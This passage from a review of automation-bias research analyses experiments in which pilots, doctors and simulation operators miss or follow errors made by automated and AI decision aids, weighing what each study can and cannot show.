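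Other evidence from the same flights is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that crews whose checklists were more automated discussed fewer pieces of information about the emergency, as one would expect if they were leaving more of the thinking to the equipment. But an experienced pilot who watched every flight from inside the cockpit gave the crews with the automatic checklist the highest ratings for communication and decision making.

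The study also had no condition without an automated cue, since every crew saw the fire warning and only the checklist differed. The comparison could show at most that an automatic checklist makes crews quicker to act on a warning, and four crews per condition are too few to establish even that.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested experienced pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the traditional dials. The pilots flew a simulated trip during which the automation sometimes failed without an alert and once gave a false fire warning. Despite their professional experience, they made omission errors on 55% of opportunities.

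According to Aviation Today, the researchers reminded the pilots before the flight that they had five other indications of an engine fire. The false warning then appeared on the engine alert display without any of the other indications, and every pilot shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Some also remembered supporting signs that had never appeared.

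The contrast between what the pilots did and what they later recommended is stronger evidence of bias than the 100% rate, because it compares their actions with their own standard. It does not quite prove bias. The pilots answered the questionnaire at leisure, whereas in the air a pilot has to weigh a possible fire against the loss of one engine, which a twin-engined airliner can usually survive. Shutting down the engine may have seemed the smaller risk. But if they had reasoned that way, at least some of them would probably have defended the decision on the questionnaire.

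Both figures from 1998 come from a study without a control group. Some of the errors behind the 55% figure would presumably have happened with conventional instruments too, and pilots obeyed fire bells long before computers displayed the alerts. The 3% that unaided students missed can't serve as the control, because the students had a much simpler task. The study is strong evidence that airline pilots make these errors in a realistic cockpit, but it only weakly supports any estimate of how many the automation caused.

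### Advice about the problem and advice about the response

If a group without an aid faces the same events, the effect of bad advice is easy to calculate:

effect of wrong advice = error rate with wrong advice − error rate without advice

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had such a group in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. They studied icing, which can affect an aircraft's wings or its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. The correct responses are nearly opposite. A pilot whose wings are about to stall should lower the nose and add power, while a pilot whose tailplane is about to stall should generally raise the nose and undo the last change to the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one problem for the other can therefore make it worse by responding promptly.

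The aid in the experiment was a simulated "smart icing system". Engineers were developing such a system at the time, and Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe how it would sense ice by measuring its effect on the aircraft's performance and control during flight. Sarter and Schroeder gave 27 pilots 20 simulated approaches each. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing how to respond.

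Without an aid, the pilots stalled in 30% of the icing encounters. Accurate advice reduced this to 18%, and inaccurate advice raised it to 89%. By the formula above, wrong advice added 59 percentage points. Unaided pilots avoided a stall 70% of the time, so the aircraft's behaviour must have provided useful evidence, which pilots with wrong advice mostly failed to use. But they had very little time, so they may have been unable to prevent some of the stalls even if they had doubted the aid.

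The figures also show how accurate such an aid has to be. Let *q* be the proportion of encounters in which the advice is wrong. The expected stall rate is

18% × (1 − *q*) + 89% × *q*

which equals the unaided rate of 30% when *q* is about 17%. An aid that is wrong more often than one time in six causes more stalls than it prevents, assuming that pilots go on trusting it to the same extent. An aid with an accuracy of 80% may sound helpful and still fail this test.

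Wrong advice did more harm when it came from a command display, and when the icing condition was unfamiliar to the pilot. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice for high-risk work unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid. One plausible reason is that a status display gives the pilot a diagnosis to compare with the evidence. A pilot who sees that there is ice on the tail still has to recall what tail icing does and how to respond, and may notice meanwhile that the aircraft isn't behaving that way. An instruction to raise the nose leaves out the diagnosis, and the pilot only has to follow it.

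In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a ground-based task. Eighteen people had to decide quickly which friendly unit should fire on which enemy target. They worked without help, with an aid that only organised the relevant information, and with aids whose advice ranged from a ranked list of every option to a single recommendation. The automation was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

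Reliable automation made decisions faster. In the 80% condition, mistakes by the automation reduced accuracy more when it gave advice than when it only organised information. This happened with all three forms of advice, including the full ranked list, so a designer can't avoid the problem just by leaving the alternatives on the screen. In the 60% condition, mistakes reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid, and the advantage of only organising information was less clear.

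Other researchers failed to replicate the difference in a 2012 experiment on a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Participants showed similar levels of complacency and automation bias whether the aid only diagnosed a fault, also recommended a repair, or carried out the repair as well. Perhaps the status display protected pilots in the icing study because they could feel how the aircraft was responding, while people managing a life-support system have to look up evidence against the aid, whichever type they use. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. The original difference may also have been partly luck, since the icing study had only nine pilots per display. The case for preferring status displays is reasonable but unsettled. There is much stronger evidence that wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice.

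### Missing advice and wrong advice

The rates of omission and commission errors in these experiments are hard to compare. In the students' flights, wrong instructions from the aid led to more errors than its silence did, but the students encountered both kinds of failure several times and knew in advance that both would occur. Someone who has just noticed a wrong instruction may become warier of the aid's instructions but not of its silence.

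Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, removed this difficulty by studying only the first failure. Participants ran a simulated process-control system and had to diagnose its faults. An aid gave two groups perfect diagnoses for several trials. Then, without warning, it gave one group no diagnosis and the other a wrong one. A third group worked without an aid throughout, as a baseline for both kinds of failure.

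While the aid worked, it reduced workload and made diagnoses faster and more accurate. When it failed, people who received no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, while those who received wrong advice lost much more accuracy. Wickens and colleagues took the first result as a sign of complacency and the second as a sign of automation bias. They recommended that decision aids show when their advice is less certain.

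Each participant experienced only one failure of the aid, so the experiment can't show whether the difference lasts once people know that the aid makes mistakes. Missing advice was also easier to deal with than an alarm that fails to sound, because participants who received no diagnosis still knew they had a fault to diagnose and had no wrong answer to mislead them. When an alarm fails to sound, the operator has no reason to start a diagnosis. The comparison between aided and unaided students is the better guide to that kind of failure.

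## Automation bias in medicine

Doctors' decision aids can fail in the same two ways as pilots'. Software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray may miss a tumour, and a program that suggests diagnoses may suggest the wrong one. Medical researchers have an advantage over those who study cockpits, because a biopsy or later examination often shows what was wrong with a patient. They can therefore test doctors, with and without the aid, on old cases where the diagnosis is known.

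### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In breast screening, radiologists and other trained readers look at mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide which women to recall for further tests. Computer-aided detection software puts prompts on areas that may be abnormal so that readers don't overlook them, but readers still judge what those areas are. In an early evaluation, one such tool, R2 ImageChecker, marked about 90% of cancers but placed an average of two prompts on each case.

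In a British trial, 50 readers looked at 180 cases with and without the prompts. The prompts made no significant difference to how many women with cancer or how many healthy women they recalled. But the software missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to show what readers do when it fails. So for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues chose 60 cases on which the software failed much more often. Thirty of the women had cancer. The software had marked nothing in nine of their cases and only the wrong places in another 11.

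Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with the prompts and recalled, on average, only 52% of the cancers. The researchers could not tell whether the prompts had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see, so they gave the same films to 19 other readers without the prompts. The table shows how often each group made the right decision.

| | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
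| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with a false prompt | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

Both explanations were partly right. Readers missed more than half of the unmarked cancers even without the software, and nearly four in five with it.

Some of those misses were probably not missed interventions, because no reader could have seen the cancer. Six senior readers reviewed the films knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used their comments to set aside six cancers as probably invisible. Among the remaining unmarked cancers, readers detected 33% with the software and 54% without it. The difference is still large, but it is based on only five cancers.

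The two groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. Readers with prompts recalled fewer women in every category, even those whose cancers the software had marked correctly. A correct prompt is unlikely to discourage a recall, so this group may have been more reluctant to recall in general. If that reluctance explains nine percentage points in every row, the missing prompts explain about 16 of the 25 points lost on unmarked cancers. But the nine-point difference could itself be due to chance.

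A newer study rules out differences between groups by testing the same readers twice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study had only ten readers, but the drop is at least as large as the earlier one.

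In both studies the software failed far more often than readers would normally expect. Alberdi and colleagues' readers knew from the trial that the tool found most cancers, and nobody told them it would now miss two in three. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting. The results are therefore best read as evidence of what happens when a familiar aid gets worse without warning.

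### Prescribing with right and wrong alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 Australian students in the last two years of medical school prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Each student did some of the prescribing with a good aid, some with a bad one and some with none. Each patient's list of medicines contained one error, such as a harmful dose or a dangerous combination of drugs. Most of the errors were serious, and one could have been lethal.

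The system gave no alerts for three of the patients. For another three, it warned about the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it warned against a safe medicine instead. The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against the built-in drug reference.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
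| Withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students missed 29 percentage points more of the dangerous prescriptions when the alert system failed to warn them than when they worked without it. When the system warned against a safe medicine, they withheld that medicine 57 percentage points more often.

The students did so badly on their own that even a poor system would have prevented many dangerous prescriptions. Let *q* be the proportion of patients for whom the alerts are wrong. The expected rate of dangerous prescriptions is

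8.3% × (1 − *q*) + 77.8% × *q*

which reaches the unaided rate of 49.1% only when *q* is about 59%. For pilots with the icing display, the corresponding figure was 17%. But withholding safe medicines follows a different pattern. Correct alerts hardly changed how often students did this, so the system would have made matters worse once it gave false alerts for about one patient in 28. Whether such a system does more good than harm depends on how a patient's risk from a dangerous drug compares with the risk from going without a necessary one.

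The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a missing alert, because the system always gave a false alert for the same patient. A student who had just removed a "dangerous" medicine may have thought the search was over, especially after working out that each list contained only one error. The false alert may therefore account for some of the 29 points.

The students and the mammogram readers made these errors even though they had only one task. In the 1993 experiments on complacency, competing tasks seemed very important, because people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly every failure. The difference may be how much work checking takes. A person can see at a glance that a gauge is in the red zone, but checking a list of medicines means looking up each drug and comparing it with the patient's history and other prescriptions. People can neglect that work even when they have nothing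 else to do. AHRQ PSNet's *Reduced verification of medication alerts increases prescribing errors*, a summary on an American patient-safety website, reports that medical students in a prescribing simulation were less likely to consult references when they had decision support, even when it was wrong.

Lyell and colleagues tried to make the task more demanding by using some lists of eight medicines instead of three and by sometimes having the system interrupt the student with a dose calculation. Neither change affected the errors that the alerts caused. But students without alerts missed about as many dangerous prescriptions on the long lists as on the short ones, so the longer lists may not have been much harder. Most of the students had never trained on an electronic prescribing system, and experienced doctors would presumably miss fewer errors without help.

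### Following wrong suggestions

Experienced radiologists also follow wrong suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the categories. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

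| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so the difference includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and any help from right ones. For example, if inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly on their own, the harm from wrong suggestions accounts for 45 of the 60 percentage points.

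The same problem affects the best-known trial with a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), which Qazi and colleagues report in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three physicians scored the participants' diagnoses, the evidence offered for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in.

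Physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some did not see its errors because they did not consult it.

Another trial makes it more likely that most of the 14-point drop represents harm rather than the loss of good advice. Sánchez reports that Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians complex cases to diagnose, and that those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% while those without it scored 74%. If mostly good advice adds only two points, losing it can't explain a drop of 14. However, the comparison is rough because the two trials used different cases, doctors and scoring.

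All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The course did not eliminate automation bias. It may have reduced it, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a nudge on 72 physicians with similar training.

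Researchers can measure the harm more directly by recording what doctors decide before they see any advice. Lyell and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment of this kind, in which Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt asked general practitioners what they would prescribe and then showed them a computer's advice. When the advice was wrong, the doctors changed a significant number of correct answers to incorrect ones.

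#### When doctors learn how often the aid is wrong

In most of these experiments, participants never found out which suggestions had been wrong. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) told participants after every case whether the recommendation had been wrong. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 recommendations, 11 of which were wrong, and won or lost points for each decision. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones.

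The participants made the right decision about 66% of the time, whereas accepting every recommendation would have made them right 48% of the time, so they were clearly not following the AI blindly. They trusted the wrong recommendations less than the right ones, but still often accepted them. Since nobody judged the cases without a recommendation, some of those acceptances may have been mistakes the participants would have made on their own. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, so the true acceptance rates may be slightly higher.

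Showing people what the AI based its answer on did not solve the problem either. In Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, 94 radiographers and student radiographers looked for fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. An AI gave them its diagnosis and a heat map of the areas that had influenced that diagnosis. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved people's accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong.

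#### When outcomes contradict the aid

Sometimes a doctor can discover that an aid is wrong only by watching what happens to many patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited 120 physicians online and asked them to treat 60 fictional patients with an experimental drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients with either label recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it.

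The 105 physicians who passed the attention checks gave the drug to 89% of patients labelled "high" and 56% of those labelled "low". Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" patients, when the correct answer for both was 50. Whom they treated did not depend significantly on their attitudes to AI or on how reliable they thought this one was.

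Part of the explanation may be that the physicians' own choices made the labels look right. Because they treated more of the "high" patients, about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the "low" group. Anyone who only counted recoveries under each label would have concluded that the AI was correct. To find the error, a physician had to compare the treated "high" patients with the treated "low" patients. At the average rates of treatment, these groups had only about 27 and 17 patients, and in samples this small the recovery rates can easily differ by 14 percentage points by chance.

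A second experiment removed the misleading pattern. The drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered whether they received it or not. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 when the correct answer was zero. People often believe a useless drug works when most patients recover anyway, even without AI, so the AI can explain only the difference of about 20 points in ratings between the two groups.

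Vinas and colleagues concede that relying on the labels may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing about the invented disease and normally work with classifications that other people have tested. This is a fair defence of the physicians' treatment decisions, at least early on, but it is less convincing for their ratings, which were supposed to reflect what they had seen.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

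Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice that an AI was breaking down. Forty-eight participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, each with a visual display, and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Eighteen participants were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians working under supervision, and 11 were experienced physicians, though the paper calls them all physicians.

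The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but wrote its recommendations themselves. The recommendations were correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each heart sound with the display from a different recording, as a further clue that the system had failed.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Every recommendation the AI made in the last block was wrong, so participants' errors were the 42% of recommendations they accepted.

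#### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others had to classify the recording and rate their confidence before seeing the recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers expected answering first, a form of cognitive forcing, to help people notice and reject wrong recommendations.

The first answers also show how well people did without the AI. The accuracy of these answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks, so fatigue and harder recordings cannot explain why performance with the AI got worse. The mismatched displays cannot explain it either, since people had already seen them when they gave their first answers. In each of the last three blocks, accuracy with the AI was higher than the AI's own but lower than that of the first answers. People in the forcing group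 often abandoned a first answer that was correct.

Overall, forcing brought no benefit. In the last block, the forcing group was right 52% of the time and the other group 65%. The effect of forcing differed significantly between blocks, but the gap in the last block doesn't establish that forcing does harm. If forcing made no difference in that block, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in 11. The result does make it unlikely that forcing protected people much against this AI.

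Other researchers have found that the order matters. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. The results might differ because an explanation can steer how a doctor looks at a case, while a bare "normal" or "abnormal" gives little direction. It is also possible that forcing people to judge first helps against an AI that is sometimes wrong but not against one that repeatedly contradicts them.

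#### Doubting oneself instead of the AI

A simple calculation shows why repeated contradiction could have this effect. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of recordings correctly and believes that the AI classifies 96% correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. The doctor should expect to disagree with the AI about 22% of the time and to be wrong in six out of seven of those disagreements, so it makes sense to change the answer.

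In the last block, however, the AI was always wrong, so this doctor would disagree with it 80% of the time. A rise from two disagreements in every ten recordings to eight is strong evidence that something has changed. The AI may have failed, or the doctor may have started to get nearly everything wrong, but the first is much more likely.

Many participants seem to have doubted themselves. In the forcing group, participants' confidence in their first answers fell from block to block, although the accuracy of those answers did not, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Across all participants, trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI's. Aviation Today proposed similar self-doubt as a reason why pilots defer to computers.

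After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%), three in each group, mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% reported a decline. The first figure is probably too low because people may notice a decline without thinking to mention it, while the wording of the question may have prompted some people to report one. Even so, most participants did not report the drop in reliability from 90% to zero, and nobody had told them when an individual recommendation was wrong.

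The researchers found no sign that experience affected the results, but with only 11 experienced physicians they could easily have missed an effect. A specialist who listens to hearts every day might well have done better, as the most experienced radiologists did. Doctors also normally have a patient in front of them and other test results to consult, but they have less time, and an AI in a hospital would probably deteriorate more slowly and less obviously.

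### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that results like these show the effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor who hears a wrong diagnosis from a respected colleague will probably make more mistakes too. If so, an experiment in which people do worse with wrong AI advice than with correct AI advice or none doesn't show that wrong advice misleads them more when it comes from a machine.

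The objection is correct about what most of these experiments can establish. Qazi, Vinas and Schlicker and their colleagues had no condition in which the same wrong advice came from a human being. The comparison that would settle the matter uses identical advice about identical cases and changes only the source that participants believe it comes from:

effect specific to automation = error rate with wrong advice labelled "AI" − error rate with the same advice labelled "human"

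The experiment would also need a group that receives no advice, to measure the total harm, and some correct advice, to show whether people follow one source more readily in general or are just worse at spotting its errors. Researchers should describe both sources as equally accurate. Otherwise participants may follow the AI because they have heard it is right 96% of the time, which would be reasonable. When Skitka's students chose between a computer and a set of gauges with stated reliabilities, they mostly based their choice on those reliabilities.

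One experiment comes close. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested how physicians respond to advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. Sánchez reports that the same incorrect advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under either label. This supports the objection, at least for written advice about a diagnosis.

The label can matter, though. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians who did not specialise in reading X-rays received only correct advice, and they made more accurate diagnoses when they thought it came from an AI. They rated its quality about the same under both labels. If an AI label makes people more willing to follow advice, it should do the same for wrong advice, but this study could not test that. In an earlier study with the same materials, experts in the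 task rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, so the label's effect may depend on how much the doctor already knows.

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent comparison for omission errors. In these errors, the reader takes the absence of marks on a mammogram to mean that nothing is there, without having been told anything false. Readers might be falsely reassured in the same way if a colleague had circled the suspicious areas. An experiment could test this by telling half of the readers that a person had made the marks.

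If the objection holds in general, it mainly changes the explanation for missed errors. A hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's errors still needs to know how many they will miss, and that number is the same whether or not they would also miss a colleague's. But warning doctors specifically about computers would be a poor remedy, because the problem would lie in how they weigh any advice.

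### Doctors who rely too little

Not all of the evidence shows doctors relying on AI too much. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while physicians with access to it scored 76% on the same cases. Physicians inclined to defer to GPT-4 would have scored closer to 92%. The researchers did not measure why the physicians scored lower. Some may have asked poor questions, and others may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

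The same doctors can rely on an AI too much and too little. In the first block of Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, participants were right 81% of the time with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all of its advice. Studies that count only how often people accept wrong advice miss the cases where they reject correct advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues therefore asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions and measured their reliance on the AI separately from their reliance on themselves (*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2025).

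AI has also improved results in large trials with real patients. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial with more than 100,000 women, in which readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. The women screened with AI support did not have more cancers appear between screenings. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, doctors found precancerous growths in 55% of patients when software pointed out possible growths, compared with 40% without it.

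AI can bring this kind of benefit even when it causes automation bias. Suppose an AI misses ten cancers in every hundred, and readers detect 39% of those ten instead of 71%, as in the eye-tracking study. Readers then miss about three more cancers per hundred because of the bias. If the prompts raise detection of the other 90 by more than four percentage points, readers will still find more cancers in total. But the patients whose cancers the AI missed are worse off than they would have been without it, which the overall detection rate does not show.

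How much harm automation bias does in practice depends on how often the advice is wrong. In the experiments, the advice was wrong in 30% to 100% of cases, and Sánchez rightly treats the results as evidence that doctors are susceptible, not as estimates of how often they go wrong at work. But some hospital systems have performed as badly as those in the experiments. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays. The cancer-detection software missed the same proportion of cancers in the test set that Alberdi and colleagues had deliberately filled with its failures.

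## The step at which the intervention is lost

The experiments with pilots and doctors mostly counted wrong decisions and showed little about how people reached them. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may never have opened the test results, or may have read them and concluded that the computer was more likely to be right. To correct an automated system's mistake, a person has to look for evidence, take it in, see that it contradicts the automation, decide to override, and then fix the fault. Failing at any of these steps leads to the same missed intervention, but the remedies differ, since a reminder to check won't help an operator who already opens every reading.

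Two lines of research recorded people's actions in enough detail to show at which step the intervention was lost. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin logged every reading that participants opened in a simulated control task. A 2026 study followed programmers as they checked the work of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software by itself.

### A task that logs every check

In the Berlin group's task, AutoCAMS, participants supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The system runs by itself until a fault occurs, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. Then an alarm comes on and a decision aid names the fault. The participant sends a repair order, and the system recovers after a minute if the order is correct. Participants also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random, so they always have something else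 to do.

The screen normally hides the tank levels, flow rates and graphs that a participant needs to check the aid's diagnosis. Clicking on one reveals it for ten seconds, and the computer logs the click. Each fault produces its own pattern of readings, so the researchers could list in advance which ones a person must open to confirm or reject a diagnosis. There are two to four of them, and the hardest diagnoses also require two trial adjustments to the system. Comparing the log with the list gives a measure of checking:

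completeness of checking = necessary readings opened ÷ necessary readings

Researchers disagree about whether operators ought to score 100%, but the measure separates people who did not look from people who looked and still made a mistake. Participants practised diagnosing faults by hand for hours before they used the aid, and the researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong.

### What people learn from meeting a failure

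In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported the first experiment to measure checking in this way. Some of the 24 participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. The first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, though not always completely. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants followed the aid when it eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked it properly.

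Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tried the same kind of training with missed alarms. Half of their 24 engineering students practised with an aid that failed to report two of ten faults. The other half practised with a perfect aid and only received a warning. In the test, the aid failed to report two of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last one. The analysis covered 23 students because one did not follow the instructions.

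| | Only warned about failures | Met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

Students who had experienced missed alarms kept a closer watch while the aid was silent. In the two minutes before a fault, they opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the other group. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly and followed the wrong one just as often. The earlier training with wrong diagnoses improved the checking of diagnoses but not the monitoring between alarms. People apparently judge the parts of an aid separately, so after a failure they learn to look for more failures of the same kind.

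The table is also relevant to the first-failure effect, for which the complacency experiments gave mixed evidence. Among students who had only received a warning, one unreported fault during the test reduced misses from 80% to 22%. The trained students missed the same share of both faults, so the second was probably not much easier to notice. The improvement is clearer than in most of the earlier experiments, but the percentages come from only about ten students.

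Bahner and colleagues concluded that omission and commission errors are independent, partly because students who made one kind were no more likely to make the other, but a sample of 23 is too small to show that. The different effects of training are better evidence that the two errors arise at different points. An omission error begins when nothing prompts a person to look for evidence, whereas in a commission error the person has a prompt but also an answer that makes looking seem unnecessary.

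The 17 students who followed the wrong diagnosis usually failed at the search step, with about 80% of them leaving at least one necessary reading unopened. They had also checked less while the aid was still right. Over the first nine faults, they opened on average 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for students who later caught the error.

### Looking but not seeing

The remaining 20% or so had opened everything they needed and still followed the aid. Manzey and colleagues found in later experiments that this was not rare.

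In the first of two experiments published in 2012, 42 engineering students worked for two hours with a decision aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Another 14 students worked without an aid, and 13 of them diagnosed the last fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. But 18 of the 42 students with the aid accepted its wrong diagnosis. That is 43%, which is 36 percentage points more than the share who got the fault wrong without an aid. A general neglect of checking does not explain the difference, because students opened on average 93.5% of the necessary readings while the aid was right.

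Over the two hours, they saved effort by opening fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which did not make the check less conclusive. The group whose aid carried out repairs as well as diagnosing faults also skipped some important steps, tending to omit the trial adjustments when a diagnosis was hard to check. This group had little practice in operating the controls during faults because the aid did it for them.

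Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every necessary reading. The log also recorded how long students spent on each reading. Those who caught the error slowed down sharply on the last fault, as one would expect if they had noticed that something didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer than when the aid had been right. The two groups had been equally fast until then, so the students who caught the error weren't just slower and more careful in general.

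Manzey and colleagues proposed that the students who missed it were "looking but not seeing". They kept clicking through the readings as they had been trained to, but no longer paid attention to what the readings showed. This is similar to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something they are looking at because their attention is elsewhere. It could also explain why participants in the complacency experiments missed failures on gauges in front of them.

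#### Remembering evidence that was not there

Reading times can't show what a person took in, so in their second experiment the researchers questioned 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings related to one another. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had first described the same experiment two years earlier, in *Misuse of automation* (2010).

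Only 11 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two critical readings compared. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

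The students' false reports resemble those of the airline pilots who, after a false engine-fire warning, remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. A student might have misread the value because they expected a normal one, and then remembered the misreading. A student who saw the low value and dismissed it might also have adjusted the memory afterwards to fit the decision. Or a student with no memory of the reading might have guessed "standard", as most people would. Asking people about the reading before they decide would avoid the problem of hindsight, but it would also prompt them to pay attention.

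Students who noticed a contradiction and then dismissed it would probably have taken longer to read, so the reading times from the first experiment make that explanation less likely. Together, the two experiments fairly strongly suggest that some people open the right evidence without registering it. It is uncertain how common this is, because 16 of the 29 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything, but researchers asked only five of those 16 what they had seen.

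The log contained a complete check for 16 of these missed interventions, so a log of opened readings can make supervision look better than it is.

Only one student in the second experiment knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Knowingly deferring to the computer was the rarest failure here. The doctors who listened to heart sounds, by contrast, often gave up a correct first answer after seeing the AI's. This may be because a doctor can doubt what she heard in a recording more easily than a student can doubt a flow meter that shows half the expected value.

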